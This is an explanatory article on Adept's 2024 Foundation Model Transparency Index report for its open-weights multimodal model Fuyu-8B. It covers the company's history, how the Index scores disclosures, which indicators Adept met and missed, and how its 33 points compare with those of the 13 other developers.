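# Adept's 2024 transparency report on Fuyu-8B

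## Adept, Fuyu-8B and how the report was made

In May 2024 the American AI startup Adept scored 33 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of how much AI developers disclose about their models. It came last of the 14 developers that Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) assessed in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*.

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers behind the Index rate each developer on one such model, its flagship. Adept's was Fuyu-8B, which takes text and images as input and returns text. Adept answered 100 questions about it in writing, and the researchers marked each answer 1 or 0. Adept's transparency report consists of these answers and marks. The meaning of its 33 points therefore depends a good deal on which questions the researchers asked and what they accepted as an answer.

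### The company and the model

Adept built AI agents, meaning systems that operate software on a user's behalf. It launched publicly in April 2022 with $65 million from investors led by Greylock and Addition, and described its product as a natural-language interface to everyday software tools. Its chief executive, David Luan, had led Google's large-model program and, before that, engineering at OpenAI. Two other founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. According to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022), Adept planned an assistant for lay users that could operate hundreds of programs, from Photoshop to Airtable. In an example from Fortune (2024), the assistant would pull figures out of documents, enter them in a spreadsheet, analyze and chart them, and then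 put together a sales presentation.

In March 2023 Adept (2023) announced that it had raised another $350 million in a round led by General Catalyst, with Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors. Forbes, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company was valued at $1 billion or more. Zee Business' *AI firm Adept gets $350 million in Series B round* noted that Vaswani and Parmar had already left. Luan stayed until June 2024, a month after the Index came out. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported that Amazon hired him and four other co-founders and agreed to license Adept's agent technology.

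Adept released Persimmon-8B, a language model, in September 2023 and Fuyu-8B on October 17. It introduced Fuyu-8B as a small version of the multimodal model that powered its product, meaning a model that handles images as well as text. "8B" refers to the model's roughly eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download these parameters, but the license, CC BY-NC 4.0, rules out commercial use, so "open weights" is a more exact description than Adept's term, "open-sourcing." In the *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, a short document published alongside the model, Adept limited the intended use to research and suggested computer control and digital agents as topics. It also called Fuyu-8B a raw release. Adept had added no fine-tuning or filtering to control undesirable outputs, and it told users to expect to fine-tune the model themselves.

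Fuyu-8B has a simple design for a model that accepts images. It splits an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector with one linear projection (h = Wx, where x lists the patch's pixel values and W is a learned matrix). These vectors go straight into the first layer of a decoder-only transformer, a network that produces text one token at a time from everything that precedes it. Fuyu-8B has no image encoder, the second neural network that many such models use to process an image before the language model reads it. The patches are ordered row by row, and a special newline character marks where each row breaks. Because a bigger image just makes a longer sequence, the model can take images of any size, and Adept could skip the separate low-resolution and high-resolution stages of training. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 345*, quoted Adept's reason for this design, which was that an agent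 has to answer questions about graphs and interfaces and find small things on a screen.

### What the Index measures

The Index is the work of researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and the MIT Media Lab. They call each of the 100 questions an indicator and sort the indicators into three groups:

- 32 upstream indicators, on how the developer built the model: the data, the people who labeled or wrote it, the computing power, the energy.
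- 33 model indicators, on the model itself: who can get access to it, what it can do, its risks, and what the developer did to reduce them.
- 35 downstream indicators, on release and use: distribution, usage policies, protection of user data, and the effects on users and markets.

Each indicator is worth one point. A developer gets the same credit for naming the input formats its model accepts as for publishing the wages of the people who annotated its training data, though publishing wages is much harder for most companies. A developer that revealed nothing about how it built its model could still score 68. Adept got one of the 32 upstream points, so nearly all of its score came from the other two groups.

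The first edition, v1.0, appeared in October 2023 and covered ten developers, not including Adept. The researchers searched the internet themselves, following a fixed protocol, and scored what they found. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For v1.1 they kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding each point, but asked the companies to supply the information.

Bommasani and colleagues had several reasons for the change. Public information about a model is scattered across blog posts, papers and terms of service, and a search can miss some of it. (In a footnote, they wonder whether information that takes a laborious search to find should count as transparency at all.) What the researchers do find may relate only indirectly to an indicator, which leaves more to the scorer's judgment. A search also gives companies no opportunity to disclose anything new. And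 it adds significantly to the cost of producing the Index, whereas with reports the developers gather the information themselves.

The new method explicitly assumes that developers know their own models best and have a strong incentive to make the best case for themselves, so the information they compile should be complete. That is plausible for a company that wants a high score, but less obviously true of one that doesn't much care or that gives the job to a few busy people.

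### From first contact to publication

Between December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers wrote to the leaders of 19 companies. In February, 14 of them named a flagship model and filed reports; 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not take part. Adept therefore ranked last among companies that had agreed to let outsiders grade them. It chose Fuyu-8B, although it had announced a newer model, Fuyu-Heavy, in January (Adept, 2024).

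In March, two researchers independently scored every developer on every indicator. Each gave 1,400 marks, and they agreed on 85.3% of them. They settled the other 206 by discussion. With about 15 disagreements per developer, a difference of a point or two between companies means little.

In April the companies received their scored reports and could contest individual marks by email and in video meetings. They could also add information to earn points they had missed. Each company then checked the final text of its report and approved its release. The researchers published all 14 reports, including Adept's, in *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Adept could therefore respond to its zeros before publication.

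Bommasani and colleagues thank Luan, Kelsey Szot, Maxwell Nye and Augustus Odena of Adept for engaging with the project, and add that the thanks do not imply endorsement by the people named. Nye and Odena signed Adept's announcement of Fuyu-8B, so at least two of Adept's contacts knew the model firsthand. Who wrote the answers is not public.

### What earns a point

A disclosure has to be explicit. The researchers give the indicator on hardware ownership as an example: a developer must state who owns the machines on which it trained the model, even if it thinks the answer is obvious. Microsoft's answer for its model Phi-2, published in Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft* (2024), was "Owner is Microsoft", which scored 1. The researchers wanted anyone to be able to re-score a report and get the same result, which would be impossible if they gave credit for what a company only implied.

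A company scores 0 on an indicator if it discloses nothing for it. Microsoft, for example, got no point for the energy it used to build Phi-2 because it gave no figure. The rule is harsher than it looks because, under v1.1, the researchers stopped searching companies' documentation for answers. In v1.0, they had sometimes found material that satisfied an indicator when the company thought it had nothing to show. A zero may mean that a company refused to answer for fear of lawsuits or competitors, that nobody copied the answer over from another document, or that somebody misread the question. Bommasani and colleagues suspected misreading in many instances.

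A developer can also earn a point by stating that it does not do something. When asked about the wages of its data workers, Microsoft answered "No human labor is involved" and earned the point. It gave the same answer to five other questions about data labor, for six points in all. A developer that says it does not filter harmful data also gets the point for describing its filter. A small company with few procedures to describe can earn each of these points with one sentence. Bommasani and colleagues also give the point to a developer that explicitly says it does not share information on an indicator. The distinction is a fine one, since Microsoft wrote "Not disclosed" in its entry on energy and earned nothing.

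There are no half-points, and no "not applicable", though several companies asked for it. In doubtful cases the researchers usually rounded up. Microsoft's entry on computing power shows this, along with the layout that every entry follows:

| Field | Microsoft's entry on compute for Phi-2 |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer disclose the compute it needed to build the model? |
| Score | 1 |
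| Disclosure | Between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) |
| Note | The standard: a figure in a suitable unit, precise to one significant digit |
| References | Disclosed during the v1.1 process |
| Justification | The range does not fix the first digit, but 10^22 is a reasonable upper bound |
| New disclosure? | Yes |

The disclosure is the company's answer, and the note sets the standard for judging it. The justification usually gives the researchers' reasons for the score or the fact they relied on. "New disclosure" records whether the information was public before the v1.1 process began. Microsoft's range doesn't strictly meet the standard in the note, but the researchers gave the point anyway. They were stricter about how Microsoft had curated its training data. Microsoft referred them to its earlier papers, where they found useful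 information but no clear description of the procedure, so they gave it a 0.

The justification field is not always reliable. In Microsoft's entry on wages, it reads "Not disclosed" beside a score of 1, and the reason for the score appears only in the disclosure field.

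## What Adept disclosed and what it withheld

Adept earned 1 of its 33 points for how it built Fuyu-8B, 14 for the model itself and 18 for its release and use. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the v1.1 paper, gives each company's mark on every indicator without the text of its answers. The marks show which points Adept missed, but not whether it left an answer blank or gave one the researchers found insufficient.

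Two other companies answered questions and still scored 0 on them. When asked who created its training data, the Israeli startup AI21 Labs replied with a general remark about who uses the internet. The German startup Aleph Alpha explained that it could not give outsiders access to its training data because German copyright law requires it to delete the data after use. So "withheld", in Adept's case, means only that what Adept disclosed, if anything, did not meet the standard for a point. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), sets out the standard for each indicator.

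| Group | Adept's points | Topics with points | Topics with none (points available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 of 32 | Compute (1 of 7) | Data (10), data labor and partners (7), methods (4), data access (2), privacy and copyright measures (2) |
| Model | 14 of 33 | Basics (5 of 6), access (3 of 3), capabilities (4 of 5), limitations (2 of 3) | Risks (7), mitigations (5), trustworthiness (2), running costs (2) |
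| Downstream | 18 of 35 | Distribution (4 of 7), usage policy (2 of 5), user interface (2 of 2), user data (3 of 3), model updates (3 of 3), feedback (2 of 3), impact (2 of 7) | Model behavior policy (3), documentation for people who build on the model (2) |

### How Adept built the model

Adept earned its only upstream point by naming the owner of the hardware on which it trained Fuyu-8B. It earned nothing on the other six compute indicators, which cover the amount of computation, training time, hardware, energy, carbon emissions and other environmental effects. The owner's name is of little use to a reader who doesn't know how many machines Adept used or how long they ran.

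These numbers depend on one another, so a company that publishes a few of them makes the rest easier to estimate or check. Writer, a startup that scored far higher than Adept on this group, reported that it trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. It put the total at 8.2 × 10^23 operations, 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emissions equivalent to 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Because Writer published these details, readers can see that the figures don't quite match. Running 1,024 chips nonstop for 74 days would take about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice what Writer reported, so either the chips were idle half the time or one of the numbers is wrong.

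For Fuyu-8B, one more number would have gone a long way. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a transformer is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. With N at about 8 billion, each token costs roughly 5 × 10^10 operations, and a trillion tokens would cost about 5 × 10^22. Anyone who knew how much data Adept used could estimate the computation, and the reverse. Adept earned no point for either.

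Adept scored 0 on all ten indicators for training data, the largest topic in the Index. The first five cover how much data the developer used, where it came from, who created it, how the developer chose its sources and how it curated the material. The next two cover whether the developer added anything, such as synthetic data, and whether it filtered out harmful content, such as violence or child sexual abuse material. The last three cover copyright, licenses and personal information.

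Some of these points are fairly easy to earn. For instance, the researchers accept an incomplete account of how a developer chose its sources. The questions on copyright, licenses and personal information are much harder, and only one of the 14 developers earned those points. If a developer can't or won't answer them, people who build on its model have no way to check whether they are complying with the licenses on the training data.

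Two more indicators concern steps to reduce the amount of personal information and copyrighted material in the data. Another two concern whether outsiders can search the training data and whether they can obtain it directly. To satisfy these, the developer has to open up the data itself rather than just describe it. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the very low scores on access to legal risk, since a dataset may turn out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

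Adept also missed all seven points on data labor and partners. The researchers ask at which stages people worked on the data, who employed them, in which countries they worked, what they earned, what instructions they received and what labor protections they had. A reasonable best effort is enough for some answers, such as the breakdown by country. The seventh question covers outside organizations that helped develop the model, whether or not they worked on data. A developer can earn that point by reporting that it worked alone.

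The four indicators on methods seem like the easiest upstream points Adept could have earned. They cover the stages of training, the training objectives, the core software frameworks and any other dependencies. Developers normally train models like Fuyu-8B to predict the next token, so disclosing that objective would have told competitors very little. Every other developer in the Index earned the point for objectives.

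Besides fear of lawsuits and competitors, companies gave Bommasani and colleagues practical reasons for not answering certain questions. Some didn't have the information and would have found it costly to produce, or needed it from someone else, such as energy figures from their computing provider. Large companies in particular struggled to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree on what to release.

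The paper doesn't tie these reasons to Adept. Fear of lawsuits could explain Adept's zeros on data, and a supplier may have held the energy figures. Neither reason would explain the zeros on software frameworks and training objectives. Those look more like the result of filling in the form quickly, although a company that preferred to say little about training would have received the same scores.

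### The model itself

Adept earned most of its 14 model points for disclosing what companies tend to publish anyway when they want people to use their models. It earned points for stating the model's input and output types, size and architecture, and for putting the key information in one central document.

Adept missed the sixth point on basics, which was for disclosing all the model's components. This is odd, because Fuyu-8B has so few components and its model card lists nearly all of them. Perhaps the researchers wanted an explicit statement that there were no others, or Adept skipped the question.

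Adept earned all three points for access, partly because the model's weights are open. The researchers check whether the developer discloses a procedure for giving outsiders access, whether outsiders can send the model inputs and see its outputs (black-box access), and whether they get full access to the model.

Adept earned four of the five points for capabilities. It described several things that Fuyu-8B can do, demonstrated them with examples that a layperson can follow, and published test results no later than the model's release. It also earned the point for reproducible results, because the researchers assume that outsiders can reproduce results on standard benchmarks. It missed the point for third-party evaluation, which requires that an independent group has tested the model and published the results, and that the developer refers to them in its own materials.

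The indicator on third-party evaluation of limitations is easier to meet because it requires only that outsiders be able to evaluate the model's limitations. Anyone who downloads Fuyu-8B can do so. Adept earned this point and the point for describing the limitations, but not the point for demonstrating them.

Adept scored nothing on the 16 remaining model indicators. Seven of these concern risks:

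- a description of the risks
- a demonstration of them that the general public can understand
- an evaluation of unintentional harms, such as bias and toxicity
- an evaluation of intentional harms, such as fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of weapons
- enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the evaluation of unintentional harms
- the same for intentional harms
- a third-party evaluation of risks

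To earn the two evaluation points, a developer must have reported the results before or at the model's initial release. Adept released Fuyu-8B before the researchers contacted any company for v1.1. If it had published no risk evaluations by then, it could not earn these points however candidly it filled in the form, and outsiders had nothing to reproduce. The zeros on evaluation therefore reflect what Adept did before the release more than how it answered the questions.

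Adept could still have described the model's risks in 2024, and doing so takes only a few sentences. The researchers give credit for any clear description of several risks, even an incomplete one, if it covers both harms from ordinary use, such as bias or false statements, and malicious uses, such as fraud or disinformation. A developer that warns only about bias gets no credit. Adept may have done that, or it may have written nothing about risks. Either way, it missed a low standard on a subject that matters a good deal for a model anyone can download.

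Five indicators concern mitigations, the model-level steps a developer takes to reduce risk. The researchers ask for a description, a demonstration, an evaluation, enough detail to reproduce the evaluation, and a third-party evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers that release open weights often miss points here because they don't say explicitly that they applied no mitigations. This probably applies to Adept, since Fuyu-8B was a raw release.

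The last four model indicators cover trustworthiness (roughly, how reliable and robust the model is), whether outsiders can reproduce the trustworthiness evaluation, and the time and computing power needed to run the model. The time and computing power are hardly sensitive for an open-weights model, since anyone with suitable hardware can measure them.

### Release and use

Adept did best on the downstream indicators, with 18 of 35 points. It disclosed the license, the terms of service, the model's distribution channels, and whether it used the model in its own products and services. It stated who may use Fuyu-8B and for what. It also earned both points on the user interface, which cover disclaimers and whether users know they are dealing with an AI system.

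Adept also earned every point on user data and model updates. The user-data indicators cover how the developer protects users' data, what it may do with them, and how outsiders can get access to usage data. The update indicators cover version numbers, a change log and a policy for retiring old models. An open release makes much of this simple, because people who run Fuyu-8B on their own machines don't send Adept their data, and their copies keep working if Adept abandons the model. Adept still had to address these points explicitly, but it had less to explain than a company that runs its model as an online service.

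Adept also got points for having a way to collect feedback and for summarizing the feedback it had received, but not for summarizing inquiries from governments.

Adept's two points on impact are more surprising. It earned them for a mechanism to monitor use and for information on downstream applications, the products and projects that other people build with the model. Developers often don't know how people use an open-weights model after downloading it. Yet all four developers that earned the point for applications had released open weights. A likely reason is that hosting sites such as Hugging Face publicly list projects that use a given model. Adept got no point for a way to compensate or otherwise help users whom the model harms. It also missed four points that no developer earned, on affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports and the geography of use.

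Adept disclosed the rules in its usage policy, but it said too little to earn the points for explaining how it enforces the policy, whether it gives users a reason when it acts against them, and how they can appeal. It may not have had an enforcement procedure to describe. A company that runs its model online can suspend an account, but Adept could not do this to somebody with a copy of Fuyu-8B on their own computer. It could in principle have taken legal action over a breach of the license.

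A model behavior policy sets out what the model may and may not do, such as which kinds of content it should refuse to produce, whereas a usage policy sets rules for people. The researchers ask developers to disclose the behavior policy, how they enforce it, and how it works together with the usage policy. Adept earned none of these three points. Amazon earned the third by explaining how its cloud service Bedrock automatically detects possible abuse, after which Amazon may question customers and suspend their access.

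The remaining zeros mostly concern the model's release. Adept lost points for not explaining how it decides whether to release a model or how it carried out this release, such as who received access at which stage. It also missed the point on detecting text the model generated. It missed both points on documentation for people who build on the model, one of which was for guidance on responsible use.

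### Points for having nothing to report

Because the researchers reward explicit denials, Adept could have earned some of the missing points with a sentence each, provided the sentence was true. There are about a dozen:

- six on data labor, if no people worked on the data
- one on partners, if Adept developed the model alone
- one on adding to the data, if it added nothing
- one on filtering harmful data, if it did no filtering
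- at least one on mitigations, if it applied none
- one on detecting generated text, if it had no means of doing so
- at least one on model behavior, if it had no policy

OpenAI earned the detection point by explaining that it had withdrawn an earlier classifier because of poor accuracy and that it could not detect text from GPT-4. On usage and behavior policies, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer without one can simply say so, while a developer that has one also has to explain its enforcement.

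Judging by the model card, Adept could truthfully have said that it applied no mitigations. It is unclear whether it could have made the other statements, and the ones about data labor would be false if it had paid anybody to label images. Even with all 12 points, Adept would have scored 45, well below the average of 58. Careless or overly brief answers can therefore explain part of its low score, but probably not most of it.

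### New disclosures

According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all 14 companies disclosed information that was not public before, for a total of 233 new pieces of information, or an average of 16.6 each. Adept therefore disclosed at least one, but the marks don't show which of its answers were new.

Bommasani and colleagues name three companies, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, for which new information accounts for roughly half the points. Adept isn't among them, so new information probably accounts for less than half of its 33 points. Its one upstream point could be new, since three companies revealed the owner of their hardware for the first time, but the paper doesn't name those three. The average company revealed something new on 16.6 indicators but gained only 14.2 points from it, so Adept may also have disclosed something new in an answer that scored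 0.

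## How the report compares with Adept's other documents

Adept had published a fair amount about Fuyu-8B before it answered the Index's questions, mainly in the model card and its October 2023 announcement. Most of its zero scores are consistent with these documents, but a few look doubtful because Adept had published something close to an answer.

### Risks, mitigations and documentation

The model card's section on limitations and bias is two sentences long. The first warns that "Faces and people in general may not be generated properly." This is an odd warning for a model that returns only text, and it reads as if it came from an image generator's card. The second sentence warns that models like this one can reinforce or worsen social biases. Elsewhere in the card, Adept lists factual depictions of people and events as out of scope because it did not train the model for them.

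Adept would still have scored zero for describing risks if the researchers had scored the model card directly. They wanted several risks, including malicious uses, and Adept names only bias.

The zeros for evaluating and demonstrating risks also fit the card. In it, Adept reports results on four tests of image understanding and none on toxicity, bias or misuse. A longer version of the card includes sample code with three examples, in which the model captions a photo of a bus, gives the bus's color and reads a life expectancy off a chart. Adept shows no example of the model failing. So it got the point for demonstrating capabilities but not the points for demonstrating limitations or risks.

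The zero for describing mitigations is harder to understand. Adept says in bold type in the card that it added no controls on undesirable outputs. The announcement had nearly the same sentence, and Clark quoted it within a week under the label "No safety features." Bommasani and colleagues blame many such zeros on the lack of an explicit statement, but that explanation hardly applies to Adept's public documents.

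Adept most likely left the entry blank. In that case, the researchers would not have considered the statement in the model card, since they no longer searched companies' documents for v1.1. Adept may instead have cited the statement, and the researchers may have found it too narrow. It covers only fine-tuning, postprocessing and sampling strategies, and Adept wrote only that it had not added "further finetuning," which doesn't specify what it did earlier in training. Either way, Adept could have contested the mark in April 2024.

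The zero on central documentation for people who build on the model is also doubtful. The longer card gives them a little documentation, including working code, an installation note and a tip on prompts (end each question with a line break). The missing point for model components is a third doubtful case. With all three points, Adept would have scored 36, still below the next-lowest company, Amazon, which had 41.

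### The license

Adept earned points for disclosing the model's license and permitted uses, but its documents differ slightly on what those uses are. The model card limits Fuyu-8B to research, while the license allows any noncommercial use as long as users credit Adept. The license would allow someone to caption family photos with Fuyu-8B, for example, even though that is outside the card's stated purpose.

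The license also has no list of harmful uses. Using the model to spread disinformation for no commercial gain would not in itself breach the license, so any rule against such uses has to come from Adept's usage policy or terms of service. Developers get credit in the Index for disclosing each of these documents, whether or not the documents are consistent with each other.

### Training data and computing power

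The model card gives no figures for Fuyu-8B's training data or the computing power Adept used, and it names no data sources. Adept's post on Fuyu-Heavy doesn't provide these details either.

The nearest thing to an answer concerns a different model. Six weeks before Fuyu-8B, Adept released the text model Persimmon-8B with a fairly detailed account of its training. Elsen, Odena and colleagues (2023), in *Releasing Persimmon-8B*, reported that the model saw 737 billion tokens, about three quarters of them text and one quarter code. They also gave the numbers needed to check this total:

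120 sequences per batch × 16,384 tokens × 375,000 steps ≈ 737 billion tokens.

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND then gives about 3.5 × 10^22 operations for a model with 8 billion parameters.

These figures don't necessarily apply to Fuyu-8B. In the announcement, as Clark quotes it, Adept described Fuyu as a transformer "with the same details as Persimmon-8B," but that passage is about architecture. Adept must have trained Fuyu-8B on images as well, which it did not use for Persimmon-8B. If Adept built Fuyu-8B by continuing to train Persimmon-8B, then 3.5 × 10^22 operations is a minimum for the two stages together. If it started afresh, the Persimmon figures give no bound. The Persimmon post contains a hint of the first possibility, since Elsen and colleagues mention 70,000 unused embeddings (slots in the model's vocabulary) for "multimodal extensions."

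Adept evidently knew how to report such numbers. Six of the seven people who signed the Fuyu-8B announcement on Adept's blog had also signed the one for Persimmon-8B. It would be surprising if none of them, including Adept's two contacts for the Index, could have found out how much data Fuyu-8B was trained on.

The contrast is similar for the time needed to run the model, on which Adept also scored 0. For Persimmon-8B, Elsen and colleagues reported about 56 tokens per second on one 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chip, given a short prompt. For Fuyu-8B, Analytics India Magazine's *Adept Releases Fuyu-8B for Multimodal AI Agents* mentions responses in under 100 milliseconds, which is hard to use without knowing the hardware and the task.

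Adept earned its one upstream point by naming the owner of its hardware. The model card doesn't name the owner. In its January 2024 post, Adept thanked Microsoft's Azure team for providing the cluster that trained Fuyu-Heavy, but this doesn't establish who owned the machines used to train Fuyu-8B. Adept may therefore have first named their owner publicly in its report.

Adept also wrote in the January post that good image data for training is scarce, and that it had put a lot of effort into collecting, curating "and even creating" it. It gave no amounts or sources. If Adept also created data for Fuyu-8B, it could not truthfully have earned the point on adding to the data by saying that it added nothing.

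### The choice of Fuyu-8B

The researchers asked each company to choose its flagship model based on a combination of resources used, capability, and effect on society. Adept made its choice in February 2024. On January 24, it had announced Fuyu-Heavy, which it called the world's third-most-capable multimodal model, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra.

Adept reported results for both Fuyu-Heavy and Fuyu-8B on two tests but did not publish a direct comparison of the models. It also reported results for Fuyu-Medium, an unreleased model listed in the Fuyu-8B model card.

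| Test | Fuyu-8B | Fuyu-Medium | Fuyu-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about images) | 74.2 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| AI2D (questions about diagrams) | 64.5 | 73.7 | 81.2 |

The results on VQAv2 are close, and Fuyu-Medium scores higher than Fuyu-Heavy, but Adept considered this test "quite flawed." The gap of almost 17 points on diagrams is probably more informative, since Adept wanted agents that could read charts and screens. Adept may not have run the tests the same way for each model, so small differences mean little.

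Fuyu-Heavy was therefore the obvious choice on capability, and very likely on resources too. Adept described four months of work on scaling up the Fuyu design, with problems in memory, training stability and the supply of images, although it never gave the model's size or cost. It also wrote that Fuyu-Heavy would "shortly" power its product for businesses and that it had already trained a successor. Even in October 2023, Adept had presented Fuyu-8B as the small version of the model in its product. The 33 points are therefore for a research release, and readers can learn little from them about the model that Adept's customers relied on.

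The case for reporting on Fuyu-8B is that it was public. Anyone could download it, and at one point Adept's Hugging Face page showed about 13,500 downloads in a month. Fuyu-Heavy was not available for download and in late January was not yet running Adept's product, so its effect on society up to then must have been small. Many of the Index's questions also only make sense for a released model, such as those about the license, distribution channels, outside access and what other people have built. Adept could reasonably have concluded that Fuyu-8B was the only model for which it had real answers.

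Other companies made similar choices. The French startup Mistral submitted Mistral 7B, although it had a stronger model, Mistral Medium, which Adept's January post had already compared with Fuyu-Heavy.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether a company's flagship was its most significant model. They worried that a developer might pick its most transparent model to raise its score. Fuyu-8B may well have been Adept's most transparent multimodal model, since Fuyu-Heavy would have lost the point for full access unless Adept released its weights. But Adept has not publicly explained its choice, and if it had only wanted points on training, Persimmon-8B would have been a better pick because its data size was published.

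### Adept after the report

The four co-founders who moved to Amazon with Luan in June 2024 were Odena, Nye, Szot and Erich Elsen, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. So all four people at Adept whom Bommasani and colleagues thanked left for Amazon within weeks of the Index's publication.

Adept stayed independent under a new chief executive, Zach Brock, who had been its head of engineering. It said that continuing with its original plan would have required devoting a lot of attention to raising money for foundation models. It would now concentrate on agents and keep using its existing models. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reported that Adept had raised more than $410 million.

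Accounts differ on how many people moved to Amazon. An Amazon memo published by GeekWire mentions the co-founders and "a few other" team members, while *Amazon Onboards Adept* puts the number at two thirds of the staff. LinkedIn listed around 100 Adept employees, and Amazon told GeekWire that about 20 would remain.

According to the memo, Amazon's non-exclusive license covered Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models and "a few datasets", and Adept could keep using them all. The memo doesn't identify the datasets, which may have had nothing to do with Fuyu-8B. Still, some of Adept's data was worth licensing, while the public had learned nothing from the Index about the data behind Fuyu-8B, though this doesn't prove that Adept kept quiet for commercial reasons.

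Adept has had little public activity since. In August 2024 it introduced the Adept Workflow Language, a language for programming web agents, and the announcement was still the newest post on its blog in October 2025. It is unclear whether the company had any staff or customers left by late 2026.

Adept's founders joined Amazon's AGI Lab in San Francisco, which Amazon set up at the end of 2024 to develop agents and which Luan led. Luan left in February 2026, and Amazon closed the lab that July, as the Hungarian technology site PCW Plus reported in *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*. Amazon said it would continue to develop large models. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, reported that it was moving resources to a new project under a robotics specialist.

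In December 2025, people could still download Fuyu-8B's weights, about 19 gigabytes, from Adept's *fuyu-8b* repository on Hugging Face. Adept can't revoke the license for people who follow its terms, so they can lawfully keep using their copies even if the repository disappears.

Adept's Hugging Face page lists the model's last update as November 4, 2023, three months before Adept filed its report, and a Hugging Face employee made the most recent edit in the repository. The page has also shown a runtime error for Adept's public demo of the model. Adept earned every point on model updates, but it seems to have had no new versions to apply its policies to. It is unclear whether anyone still reads the feedback or enforces the usage policy. Companies earn points on the Index for disclosing such arrangements in 2024, but the scores can't show whether Adept's arrangements survived the departure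 of its leaders a month later.

Nvidia, which had invested in Adept, also offered Fuyu-8B as an online service. Its description of the service, *fuyu-8b*, refers users to Adept's model card and lists the model's version as "N/A". By December 2026, Nvidia had marked the service as deprecated on the page *fuyu-8b Model by Adept* and was telling users to switch to another model.

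## Adept's score beside those of other developers

The 14 developers in v1.1 scored between 33 and 85, with a mean of 57.93 and a standard deviation of 13.98. Bommasani and colleagues also give each developer's points in the three groups of indicators.

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Upstream (32) | Model (33) | Downstream (35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow | StarCoder | Open | 32 | 25 | 28 | 85 |
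| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 21 | 25 | 29 | 75 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | Closed | 21 | 25 | 29 | 75 |
| IBM | Granite | Closed | 22 | 22 | 20 | 64 |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | Open | 20 | 18 | 24 | 62 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | Open | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 |
| Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | Open | 17 | 16 | 25 | 58 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | Closed | 20 | 17 | 19 | 56 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Open | 15 | 19 | 21 | 55 |
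| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Closed | 7 | 21 | 23 | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 7 | 20 | 22 | 49 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Closed | 6 | 18 | 23 | 47 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Closed | 3 | 19 | 19 | 41 |
| Adept | Fuyu-8B | Open | 1 | 14 | 18 | 33 |
| Mean | | | 14.8 | 20.3 | 22.9 | 57.93 |

Adept scored 8 points below Amazon and about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. It came last in each of the three groups, but only by a point or two.

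### Where Adept fell behind

Adept scored 24.9 points below the mean. More than half of that gap, about 13.8 points, was in the upstream category, which covers how developers build their models. About 6.3 points were in the model category and 4.9 in the downstream category (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

Adept's upstream score was less unusual than that split makes it look, because upstream scores varied more between developers. Their standard deviation was 8.8, compared with 3.6 for both the model and downstream scores. Adept was about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean upstream, 1.7 below for the model and 1.3 below downstream.

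The upstream scores also fall into two clusters. Nine developers earned 15 points or more, while Adept, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earned 7 or fewer. The four larger companies in the lower cluster averaged 47 points overall, 14 more than Adept. That gap is spread fairly evenly, with 4.75 points upstream, 5.5 for the model and 3.75 downstream. Adept's silence about training put it in the lower cluster, but accounts for only about a third of its gap with the other four.

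Adept mostly disclosed what nearly every other developer disclosed. At least 12 of the 14 developers satisfied each of 32 indicators, and Adept satisfied 26 of these. On the other 68 indicators, the average developer earned 28 points and Adept earned 7, which accounts for about 21 points of Adept's overall shortfall.

Adept earned its one upstream point by naming the owner of its hardware. Twelve developers, including Adept, did this, all except Amazon and Stability AI. Eight developers disclosed the size of their training data and seven disclosed the energy they used, but Adept disclosed neither.

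Adept, Amazon and Google each scored 0 on all ten training data indicators. Only Adept scored 0 on data labor and on training methods. It was also the only developer that did not receive the point for providing central documentation to people who build on the model, though that score looked doubtful given what Adept had already published.

Adept was the only developer to score 0 on all seven risk indicators. Twelve developers described their model's risks, but Adept and Microsoft did not. Microsoft did earn two points for evaluating unintentional harms in a way that outsiders could reproduce. Only five developers earned the point for evaluating unintentional harms, and only four earned the point for evaluating intentional ones.

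Adept did best, relative to the others, on impact. It earned two of the seven points, which tied it for first place with AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Google. It shared the point for downstream applications only with Meta, Stability AI and the group behind StarCoder. (BigCode is an open research collaboration backed by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, and the Index treats the three as one developer.)

### Open weights and disclosure

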